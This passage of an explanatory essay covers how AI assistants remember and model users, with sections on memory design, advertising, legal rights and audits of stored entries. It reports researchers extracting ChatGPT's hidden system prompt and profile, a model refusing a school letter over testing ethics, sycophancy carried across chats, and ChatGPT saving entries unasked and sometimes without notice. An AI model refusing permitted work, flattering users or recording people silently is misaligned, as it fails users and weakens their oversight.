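# How much users want AI assistants to model and remember them

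## What it means for an assistant to remember and model a user

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a reply. Early versions began every conversation with no information about the user. All three companies have since added memory, meaning information about a user that an assistant keeps from one conversation and can use in later ones. A user who mentions in March that they are vegetarian can ask in June for a week of dinners and get a list without meat.

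Memory saves people from repeating themselves. It also gives a company a growing description of each user, including things the user never said but the assistant inferred. People disagree about how much of this is welcome. Some want assistants to learn as much as they can, and some would leave the choice to each user. Others would judge by the setting where the information came up, and still others want assistants to model users less. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how the software works.

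### How stored text reaches the model

Training sets a language model's internal numbers, and an ordinary chat does not change them. Within a conversation, the model can draw only on its training and the text in its context: the company's instructions, the messages so far, and anything else the assistant's software adds. To give the assistant memory, the software saves notes about the user outside the model and adds them to the context of later conversations.

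Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for models that receive such notes, wrote the procedure down formally. A user's memory is a set *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}. Each *m* is a memory entry, one stored statement about a user, such as "User is vegetarian". When the user opens a new conversation with a question *q*, the software builds a prompt *p*:

*p* = [*M* || *q*]

The double bar joins two pieces of text end to end. In practice, the entries go into the system prompt, often as bullet points. The system prompt is the block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The model *f* then produces a reply *y* ~ *f*(· | *p*). This means that *f* gives each possible reply a probability that depends on the whole of *p*, and *y* is one draw from those probabilities.

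This formula puts every stored entry in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant. If *q* is about a tax form, the prompt still includes the line about vegetarian food, which stays out of the answer only if the model ignores it. Pulipaka and colleagues built their tests to measure how often models fail to ignore such entries. They call the formula the simplest setting. Other designs search the stored material first and add only the pieces that seem relevant to the question. In both cases, the reply depends on text that the user did not type in that conversation and may not know is there.

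### ChatGPT's path from saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT's users in February 2024 and dates the launch to that April. In its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company explained that a user could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could pick up details by itself. In one of its examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish but doesn't ask ChatGPT to remember it. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

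The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) explained the mechanism in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, after getting ChatGPT to print its system prompt. The prompt gave the model a tool called "bio". If the model addressed a message to that tool during a conversation, the software saved the message as a note and showed it to the model in future conversations. So the model that wrote the answers also chose which remarks to save. Users could read the notes in their settings and delete them one by one. From September 2024, ChatGPT displayed a notice each time it updated memory. The notes were stored separately from the chats, so deleting a chat did not delete the notes made from it.

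In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, OpenAI's head of personalization, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, likened this first design to a notebook. It missed a great deal because ChatGPT needed a strong cue before it wrote anything down, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes also went out of date. According to Thurrott (2026), OpenAI gave the example of two entries stored together, one about training for a marathon and the other about a sprained ankle.

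On April 10, 2025 OpenAI gave paying users a second kind of memory, which drew on all their past chats. Free users got a lighter version, with short-term continuity only, that June. A background process now worked through a user's conversations and wrote a profile, and nobody had to ask it to. OpenAI did not publish the details, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print the text that it received at the start of a chat. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), Rehberger's account of the result, lists six sections:

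- the saved notes from the bio tool, each with a date;
- "assistant response preferences", 15 entries on how this user likes answers;
- highlights of past topics, 8 entries, some of them about conversations from 2023;
- "helpful user insights", 14 entries such as name, profession and city;
- about 40 recent conversations, with everything the user had typed and none of ChatGPT's replies;
- data about the account and the device, down to the screen size and the use of dark mode.

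Many of the profile's entries carried a confidence label, which in Rehberger's account was always "high". Rehberger also asked three times about specific one-off conversations from roughly a year before. ChatGPT had no record of them, which suggests that in 2025 it worked from a summary and could not search the archive. Such printouts are imperfect evidence because the model can invent lines, and one of Rehberger's included three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. The overall layout is better supported, since Rehberger saw it on two accounts and Willison got a profile in the same form using a prompt that named four of the headings.

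Willison's profile illustrates what such a process writes. One entry, reproduced in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), reads "User is an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans." The evidence for it included pelican jokes and made-up pelican scenarios as well as wildlife spotting. Another entry describes a user who "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone." This is an inference, a conclusion the user did not state, but the software stored it next to plain facts in the same flat style. The account data included a count of messages with "good interaction quality" and the impossible statistic that Willison had been active on two days out of the last one.

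The profile soon showed up in answers. Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT supplied the costume and put a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the name of Willison's home town, in the background. Asked about the sign, it replied that it was matching the setting of the photo and that Willison had mentioned being there before. This is personalization, changing an answer because of who the user is or what is known about them, and in this case the user had no use for it. Willison's larger complaint was about control. A user could read the old notes and prune them, while the new profile had no page in the settings at all. (OpenAI later added an option that keeps a project's memory apart from everything else, which Willison had asked for.)

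OpenAI replaced this arrangement on June 4, 2026. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI calls the background process "dreaming" and describes the 2025 profile, in retrospect, as its first version. Dreaming reviews many conversations and rewrites ChatGPT's memory as a whole, whereas the bio tool could only add one line at a time. One aim is to keep entries true as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and a request for late-night takeaway then brings up restaurants near home. OpenAI reports gains in recall on its own tests. It also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer them the system.

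The new version came with a memory summary, a page where users can read the highlights, correct them, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. OpenAI warns in its help article, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the page can leave out details, and outside audits of what ChatGPT stores have also examined this gap. Memory can now draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail, depending on the plan and the country. ChatGPT searches these sources only when context seems likely to help. The formula *p* = [*M* || *q*] therefore describes the 2024 notes better than the present system, in which much of the choosing happens before the model answers. Users who prefer the old list of separate notes can switch back to it where OpenAI offers the option.

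### Gemini and Claude

Gemini remembers users in the same two basic ways. Users can ask it to save something, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes the example "Remember that I don't own a car." A separate setting lets Gemini carry over details and preferences from earlier conversations, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes it as on by default.

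Google's Gemini can draw on a wider range of material than its rivals can. Personal Intelligence, introduced in January 2026, lets users connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their search and map history, and choose which of these Gemini may see. Few people's mail and photographs would fit into a prompt, a difficulty that Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls the context packing problem. Gemini therefore has to select material, and Google says it does so by assessing whether past chats, instructions or app data could help with the prompt. In November 2026 Gemini also gained a memory summary, which sorts stored information into categories such as work and relationships and keeps a history of changes. Google said the summary was limited to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a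 free account abroad.

Claude used to write one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours, and a few organizations still have that version. The current version, announced in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, saves short files by topic during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the new date will be available in the next chat. Claude searches old conversations with a separate tool, and the user can see each search as it happens. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory and search have separate settings.

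The companies differ most clearly over sensitive subjects. By default, Claude saves nothing about health, religion, politics, ethnicity or gender identity. Users can turn these topics on, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. It won't save a few things even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless a user requested it. In its October 2026 help article, OpenAI takes a looser position, saying that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it and that users who object should review their settings or use a temporary chat. The looser rule can arguably help users. Wadsworth Kaplan told Axios about asking ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four, ChatGPT proposed a fifth based on lab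 results uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

### Memory and the user model

A user model is the assistant's whole picture of a user, whether stated or inferred, stored or formed within one conversation. It is therefore broader than the assistant's memory. Suppose someone asks for help with a school essay due tomorrow, misspells half the words and types in short, cross sentences. An assistant could take the writer for a tired teenager and answer in simpler, gentler language. It may save nothing when the chat closes. In that case, *M* in the formula is empty throughout, and the inference about age and mood comes entirely from the messages in the conversation.

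Gemini and ChatGPT both have settings that limit memory, but neither prevents the model from forming a view of the user from what they type. In Gemini, a user can turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat. Gemini then stops using past chats, saved instructions and connected apps, but Google says it can still use earlier parts of the same chat as context. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories, and before starting one the user chooses whether it can draw on existing memories.

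Memory can also exist with hardly any modeling. An assistant that saves "I don't own a car" at the user's request and repeats it word for word isn't guessing at anything. The distinction matters for the debate because some common worries are about memory and others are about modeling. Stale entries, leaks and the size of the file are problems of memory, and deleting the file does much to solve them. Users who dislike an assistant drawing conclusions about them are objecting to the user model, and will have the same objection in a chat that isn't saved.

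### A dinner request and a work trip

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a week of dinners without alcohol or raw fish, and gives no reason. A month later, the user starts a new conversation and asks for help planning a work trip. From the earlier chat, the assistant could infer that the user is pregnant. OpenAI's demonstration of dreaming is similar but involves less private information. In it, a user asks for ideas for the free days after a work trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT fills in a taste for wildlife photography and quiet restaurants from earlier chats.

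The assistant, or the company that designs it, must make four decisions about that possibility, starting with what to infer. Pregnancy fits the request, but so does a religious rule against alcohol and a dislike of sushi, a course of medicine, or a pregnant friend coming to stay. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes an error like the last one, in which the assistant attributes someone else's situation to the user. Gemini may conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a user loves golf, when the user goes there only because their son plays.

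An assistant with memory also has to decide what to keep and for how long. "User asked for dinners without alcohol or raw fish" records what happened, while "User is pregnant" records a guess that, once saved, looks like any other entry. Claude's default would exclude the second as a health matter. It might also exclude a version of the first, since Anthropic's own example of a sensitive topic is a gluten allergy, which most people would freely tell a waiter about. Some entries also go out of date unnoticed. A trip to Singapore has an end date, but a pregnancy can end without the user ever telling the assistant, and the entry would then be harmful. The Axios reporter who covered ChatGPT's memory asked it to draw a portrait based on what it remembered, and the portrait included a wedding ring although the marriage was over.

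Even if the guess isn't stored, the model can make it again. If the plain entry about food is in *M* when the user asks about the trip, the model can draw the same conclusion from it while writing the itinerary. Rules about storage therefore don't remove the need for rules about inference.

The assistant must separately decide what to use. It could look for restaurants with plenty of cooked dishes and leave out the winery tour, relying only on what the user said. Or it could act on the guess, by favouring shorter flights and checking the airline's rules for pregnant passengers. The user might not see some of this happen. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may include remembered details such as dietary preferences in its web searches, so these details can affect which restaurants it finds before it starts writing its answer.

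Finally, the assistant has to decide what to mention. An itinerary that opens with "since you are pregnant" gives the user a chance to correct a mistake, but it also puts the guess in writing, where colleagues may see it if the user forwards the plan. Leaving the guess out avoids this, but then the user can't tell why the plan came out as it did. ChatGPT has a button labelled "Don't mention this again" that seems to apply to this decision. OpenAI's help article says the button reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original source in place. The article also presents it as an alternative to telling ChatGPT not to use the information at all, which is a different request. If the user planning the trip pressed the button, ChatGPT should say "pregnant" less often, but it might still choose short flights.

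## The case for assistants that learn as much as they can

On April 10, 2025, the day ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the feature pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT*, 2025). In a podcast quoted in Barchart's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says we are heading towards a world*, Altman said he could now ask a question in a few words because ChatGPT had enough context on the rest of his life to work out what he wanted. He expects that in the future, "if you want, the AI will just have unbelievable context on your life". Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave to investors, extends that context from conversations to emails.

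Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case that July in a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*. He argued that the most useful AI would be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals", and that people would reach it through devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do. A longer Meta essay from August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, gives examples from Zuckerberg's own life. An AI agent monitors his sleep, watches his training sessions and comments on them, and plans weekend baking with a daughter, including ordering the ingredients. Few people would type all that into a chat, so such an assistant has to gather much of it itself. Google has started with data it already holds, letting Gemini read a user's mail, photos and search history.

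### How a system could learn that much

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Meta and two universities, shows what building such a user model might involve. It is based on more than a million records of social-media activity, covering 200 users over 30 days. Each user is a composite, resampled from a pool of about ten real people. Only about 5 percent of the signals were explicit, such as a like or a comment. The rest were implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it.

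For each clear enough signal, a language model proposed up to three preferences that might explain it. The researchers then looked for support elsewhere in the user's history and gave each proposed preference a score

*s* = *e* + 0.5*i*

where *e* is the number of explicit actions that support it and *i* the number of implicit ones. A lasting preference needed a score of 20 if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, which works out at 100 lingering looks. A passing interest, in a trip for example, needed only 3. On top of the surviving preferences the system added "hidden personas", guesses at the motives behind them.

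This is a test bed, and no company has announced a product that works exactly this way, but it shows that an assistant that learns as much as it can would mostly rely on inference. The thresholds exist because a single signal is poor evidence. Someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it or may have been interrupted.

### Why people might want it

The simplest argument is that users could stop repeating themselves. Before ChatGPT had memory, OpenAI offered custom instructions, which a user writes once and ChatGPT applies in every chat. That works for "use bullet points", but the user has to foresee what ChatGPT will need to know. Metz (2024), in *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now*, describes a fuller version of OpenAI's birthday-card example. OpenAI's Joanne Jang mentioned a toddler's age, love of jellyfish and liking for pink in three separate chats,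 and ChatGPT used all three in the card. The argument is sound, but it supports only a modest memory, because Jang had stated all of those facts and an assistant that saved statements and inferred nothing could have made the same card.

A stronger argument is that advice has to fit a person's circumstances, and people often don't know which of their circumstances matter. OpenAI illustrates this with a diver who asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT lists types of parts and leaves the diver to work out which camera, housing and flash go together. With memory, it recommends a trigger for one of the two different flash models the diver owns and warns that probably no single trigger will work for both. A diver who didn't know this might have mentioned only one flash.

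The vaccination case that Wadsworth Kaplan described to Axios has the same structure, with higher stakes. ChatGPT connected the old lab results to the trip, so Wadsworth Kaplan didn't have to. An assistant that didn't keep health information would have missed the connection. The example favours keeping a lot, since nobody can say in advance which old detail will matter. But it is one anecdote from the person in charge of the feature. A nurse was there to check the suggestion, and bad suggestions prompted by memory are less likely to reach a reporter.

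A third argument is that continuity is part of being cared for. A family doctor who has seen the same patient for twenty years notices a change that a stranger would miss, and a friend asks how the interview went. An assistant that remembers nothing from earlier conversations can do neither. OpenAI describes memory in roughly these terms, as "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you". Software could plausibly do the practical part of what the doctor does, such as noticing that a user has mentioned bad sleep four weeks running. It is less clear whether software can also provide the care, since people value being remembered by someone partly because it takes that person's attention, and storing a database entry doesn't require any.

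A system that keeps records without understanding them can also hurt people. Axios cites the blogger Eric Meyer, who coined the phrase "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty" after Facebook made a cheerful review of his year with pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. Someone who favours deep memory could answer that a system that knew about the death would have left the pictures out. It might, but only if it also judged well when to bring something up, and more data doesn't guarantee that.

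The last argument is that an answer meant for everyone is built for a default user. In OpenAI's Singapore example, the itinerary written without memory includes crowded food halls, cocktail bars and perhaps a beach club, which would suit someone sociable who can stand the heat. The actual user sleeps badly without strong air conditioning, dislikes cramped seating when eating alone and wants to photograph animals, so the itinerary written with memory has a bird park, a night safari and restaurants that take reservations. If the argument is right, users who differ most from the default lose the most when an assistant knows nothing about them.

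Zuckerberg makes a political version of this argument: people hold different values, so an assistant with one built-in set will serve some of them badly. He cites a model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Meta therefore wants to define alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as making each agent share its own user's goals. The agent would need to know those goals first. The school letter is an odd example, though, because the model didn't need to know anything about the writer to help, and a company could fix that refusal for every user at once. The Singapore case is a better example, although the traveller could also have told the assistant that they hate crowds.

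### OpenAI's tests of its own memory

When OpenAI released its current memory system in June 2026, it compared three generations of ChatGPT's memory: the saved notes of 2024, the notes plus the first background profile of 2025, and the new version of dreaming. To test recall, it asked questions that depended on a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. To test preferences, it checked whether the model respected something the user had said before, for instance by suggesting meatless meals to a vegetarian. To test whether the model stayed current, it used questions whose right answer changes with time, such as a request for takeaway after the user has flown home from Singapore.

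OpenAI published the results as charts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports most of the scores, and AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* gives the 2024 score for staying current.

| Ability tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
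| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, and the lowest score in the table explains why OpenAI talks so much about stale notes. But in 2026 ChatGPT still failed about one in six recall questions and more than a quarter of questions about preferences. These failures put a user who has stopped mentioning a nut allergy, because the assistant is supposed to know about it, at greater risk than one who never relied on memory.

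The tests also measure only whether an assistant uses personal information when it should. In each of OpenAI's examples, the right answer needs such information, so an assistant that brought up a user's diet in every reply, including one about a tax form, could still get full marks. Using personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive or unwelcome is called over-personalization. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it grows as models get better at using personal information, and they call this the "over-personalization tax". In their experiments, adding memory software made the problem worse for some models and better for others, so a higher recall score doesn't show whether an assistant over-personalizes more or less.

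The scores also don't measure whether the user wanted ChatGPT to keep the fact, or whether the personalized answer was sounder than the generic one. In July 2026, Quartz raised a related worry that memory can carry an agreeable answer into ChatGPT's replies on another subject weeks later. This would spread sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate, and a test of recall could count it as success.

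### Lock-in and advertising

Critics of deep memory point out that the companies recommending it stand to profit. When memory was first announced, Metz noted that a detailed history of each user is an effective way to "lock in customers". Someone who has spent three years with one assistant would have to start again with another, so they may stay even if the other is better or cheaper. The same memory that provides the benefit Altman describes also makes leaving harder, increasingly so as it improves. Users could copy their memory summary into a rival product, but OpenAI's summary leaves things out, and a profile built from thousands of small signals may not fit on a readable page.

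Advertising is the other source of profit. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its Free plan and its cheap Go plan. By August it had extended them to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. It can also use memory if the user has switched on both memory and ad personalization, according to its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users who turn off this use of past chats and memory see ads based on the current chat. Temporary chats have no ads.

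The rules are stricter in the European Union. Cornelißen (2026) found in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's EU privacy policy makes consent the legal basis for ads that draw on earlier chats. OpenAI can show generic ads, based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, without asking. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes an opt-in version of this, in which a question about mattresses can bring up an ad but ads don't yet draw on anything remembered from earlier chats.

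Google already shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. The same month, Google changed its privacy policy to make clear that it could use information shared through Personal Intelligence to personalize ads. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search …* (2026) adds that Google doesn't target ads by the contents of Gmail, Drive and Photos by default, though connecting them to other Google services may change that. Google also appears to be planning ads for the Gemini app. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) describes a job listing for someone to build them. The listing mentions using several messages in a chat to work out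 which ads are relevant. Google later gave the job a less explicit title, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026).

Meta announced in October 2025 that in most countries it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see, starting that December. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg doesn't mention advertising but promises a fully private mode, modeled on WhatsApp's encryption, in which even Meta can't see a user's information. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* objects that the pitch conflicts with Meta's record on privacy and attention.

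OpenAI responds that ads pay for wider free access, that they run on separate systems and don't influence ChatGPT's replies, and that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, never chats or memories. It keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics. Free users can also refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages and no image generation. Zuckerberg adds that companies have a commercial reason to behave well, because people won't adopt an agent they don't trust with sensitive details. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few users dismissed them, but users who don't close an ad haven't necessarily agreed to how it was chosen.

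Much of this reply is about what advertisers can see, which is only part of the complaint. In 2025 OpenAI's Samir Ahmed told Axios, "Your memories are only visible to you." Advertisers still can't read them, but OpenAI's own ad system can now use them. The rule about health governs where an ad appears, but the help page sets no matching limit on which memories can help select an ad in another conversation. It is therefore unclear whether a remembered request for dinners without alcohol or raw fish could influence the ads next to a travel plan.

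Advertisers can also target ChatGPT users by uploading lists of email addresses or phone numbers to match against their accounts, according to tests by the news site 404 Media summarized in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI replied that this targeting requires at least 25,000 matched users, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that it usually deletes the uploaded lists within 24 hours.

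Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, is more concerned about the incentives. In April 2026 OpenAI began selling ads by the click, which lets marketers compare its results directly with those of Google and Meta. If ChatGPT's ads do worse, Battelle expects OpenAI to change its products until the ads do better. OpenAI says it puts user trust above revenue. Still, a company paid by the click has a reason to learn things about users that wouldn't improve its answers, and the arguments about divers and vaccinations don't support that kind of learning.

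The advertising objection is weaker when people pay for the assistant. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, and they were the first to get the deeper memory. But lock-in affects them at least as much as anyone, since they would lose the most by switching.

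## The case for letting each user decide

The arguments for deep memory show that some people would gain from it, but not that everyone wants it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China about assistants that look up stored notes, chiefly ChatGPT. One looked forward to an assistant that would be "like someone who knows you". Another said "I don't want this kind of memory" and hoped each task would stay separate from the last. A setting can suit both of them, which no single policy can do. On this view, companies should build the controls and let users decide.

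Users also know things about their situation that a company doesn't. A pregnant user who asks for dinners without alcohol or raw fish may have told everyone about the pregnancy or nobody, and the company doesn't know which. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people in the United States about times they had wanted an assistant to forget something, and sorted the 179 incidents into 15 kinds of information. Privacy law already treats some of these kinds, such as health, as sensitive. But a company that relied on the usual legal lists would have missed others, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, which the companies' memory policies also leave out.

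The argument can also rest on a right to control information about oneself. If people have that right, an assistant would have to ask them even if it could predict their wishes perfectly. The right took legal form in a German dispute about a census.

### From the German census to the GDPR

West Germany's 1983 census law required residents to state their religion, main source of income and means of transport to work, among other things, and anyone who refused faced a fine. It also let officials correct local population registers from the answers and pass individual records, without names, to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the questions, with extra safeguards, but struck down these transfers. The judges based the decision on a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets each person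 decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data.

The judges started from the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of personality. Computers can store facts indefinitely, find them in seconds and combine them into a nearly complete profile that the person can't check. People who can't tell who knows what about them may avoid doing anything unusual. The judges' example was someone who stays away from a public assembly because the authorities might record who came. They concluded that people need control over their personal data to act freely, and that a democracy needs citizens who act freely. They also concluded that no data is insignificant any more, because a harmless fact can become revealing once a computer links it to others.

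The case was about information that the state forces people to hand over. Nobody has to use ChatGPT, and a user who dislikes its memory can turn it off or leave, so the ruling doesn't settle what an assistant may keep. Part of the reasoning still applies, though. Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed said they already filtered out or disguised personal details before typing, which is a mild form of the caution that worried the judges. The judges also set a limit that matters for assistants. They held that personal information reflects a person's dealings with others, so it never belongs to that person alone.

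The ruling still influences how German lawyers read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, according to the legal commentary *German Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), judgment of 15 December 1983*. The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and delete data about them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) applies it to a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic, the user has a right to have the mistake corrected. Californian law expressly treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so a guess such as "User is pregnant" can carry the same rights there as something the user stated.

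### What the interviewees wanted to control

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted control over the assistant's memory at every stage. They wanted to approve or rewrite each entry before the assistant saved it, and to search, edit and delete entries afterwards. They also wanted to organize entries like a book with a table of contents, have some deleted automatically after a set time, and choose which sets of memories the assistant could use for a given purpose. One interviewee complained that ChatGPT showed when it saved a new memory but never showed which memories it had used in an answer.

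Interviewees were especially uneasy about the assistant making inferences about them, which one compared to "running naked". They wanted it to tell them what it had inferred and how confident it was, and to let them delete the inference. One wanted to be able to tell it to "shut up" about a topic.

ChatGPT has since added some of these features. A temporary chat now works much like the private browsing window that one interviewee imagined, and a list of sources can appear under a personalized answer. But OpenAI's help article doesn't describe a timer for entries or a way for users to approve an entry before ChatGPT saves it.

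These wishes come from a small group, most of them students in their twenties, and it is easy to say yes to another control in an interview. Some of the same people hadn't used the controls they had. One had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it, and others believed that an assistant forgot everything when a chat ended. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more choices can tire users, but still suggest that each new entry stay "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it.

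### Who writes the entries

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence of how much users decide at present. It studied ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had obtained under the GDPR's right of access and donated to research. The histories of 65 donors contained a total of 2,050 memory entries saved through the bio tool. The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found one for only 84 entries, or 4 percent, so ChatGPT had written the other 96 percent without a detected request.

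A keyword search can miss requests. "From now on, keep it short" is a request for a lasting change, but it contains none of the words that Dash and colleagues list. Those words are also English, while 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reduced the language problem by searching for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. It also allowed for misspellings. A third and larger count, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used the language model GPT-5 to judge whether the user had made such a request.

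| Audit | Users with entries | Items examined | Without a detected request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 65 | 2,050 entries | 96% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 logs, grouped by conversation | 95.4% |
| Garimella | 766 | 12,112 entries | 99.4% |

The last two rows probably describe the same people, since both audits used donated histories and ended up with 766 users. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the findings hold more widely, but comparing them is a useful check on method. Requests made up 4.6 percent of the items in one audit and 0.6 percent in the other, so the exact share depends heavily on how researchers count. In both, ChatGPT wrote nearly all the items without being asked.

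Users may not have objected. Someone who mentions a nut allergy may be glad that ChatGPT saved it. But the result fits poorly with OpenAI's memory documentation, where the phrase "You're in control" appears five times, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). For most entries, control has meant being able to remove them afterwards, which requires knowing they exist. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT, it didn't show the "memory updated" notice every time it saved an entry.

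### What the entries contain

Garimella judged that about 65 percent of entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works, such as "User is learning intermediate Mandarin". Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label their entries and found personal data in 28 percent, using the GDPR's broad definition, which includes a name or a job. The GDPR gives extra protection to a narrower category, covering subjects such as health, religion and politics. Only 7 percent of entries fell into it, but 54 percent of the participants had at least one such entry.

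GPT-4o also labeled 52 percent of entries as containing psychological content. One entry describes a user's fear of failing at major career decisions. But the label covers any mental state, including wishes and preferences, and nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire. One example is a user who said their hair looked like a basket of bananas. The 52 percent therefore includes both intimate insights and remarks that few people would mind an assistant keeping.

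The personal-data figures are also less certain than the psychological ones. Two researchers checked samples by hand, and GPT-4o's results matched theirs 93 percent of the time on psychological content but only 74 percent on personal data.

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the content in memory entries was grounded in what users had said, measured by word overlap between each entry and the user's whole history. That history includes earlier memory entries, so an entry can score well by repeating an older one. The figure drops to 47 percent when each entry is compared only with the message that prompted it. In a separate test, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4o read each entry beside the history and rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. One weakly supported entry, "User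 likes Nirvana", was saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. Some unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

Rare entries can do the most damage. Garimella found 84 that touched on subjects such as addiction, domestic violence or immigration status, and two that contained working credentials, including the username and password for a student's database. Harmless entries can also be risky when combined. Garimella's example is a file recording that a user lives in Berlin, is a senior data engineer at SAP and has a pregnant wife called Maria. Each fact fits many people, but together they might identify the user, the kind of linking that worried the census judges.

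Another 703 entries, or 5.8 percent, contained identifying information about people other than the user, such as a child's age, an ex-partner's behaviour or a colleague's opinions. More than a quarter of the users had at least one such entry. This is a problem for the view that each user should decide, because the user would be deciding about other people's information. Maria can't inspect her husband's memory file, so giving him perfect controls wouldn't help her.

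Zaman and Hoque counted health-related disclosures in 41 percent of the logs, but 62 percent of those disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation, and only about 4 percent were symptoms. The model that labeled the logs also scored 82 percent of all of them as carrying no privacy risk, which must include many that it counted as containing disclosures. The audit's better evidence for letting users decide is the individual entries that turn a passing complaint into a lasting trait. A user who asks about a cough may be well a week later, while the entry still describes someone with a persistent cough.

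Garimella did the analysis in a few hours for less than ten dollars and calls it a first pass that may contain errors. All three audits cover the bio tool's notes, so they can't show how often dreaming stores the same kinds of information.

### Deleting a memory

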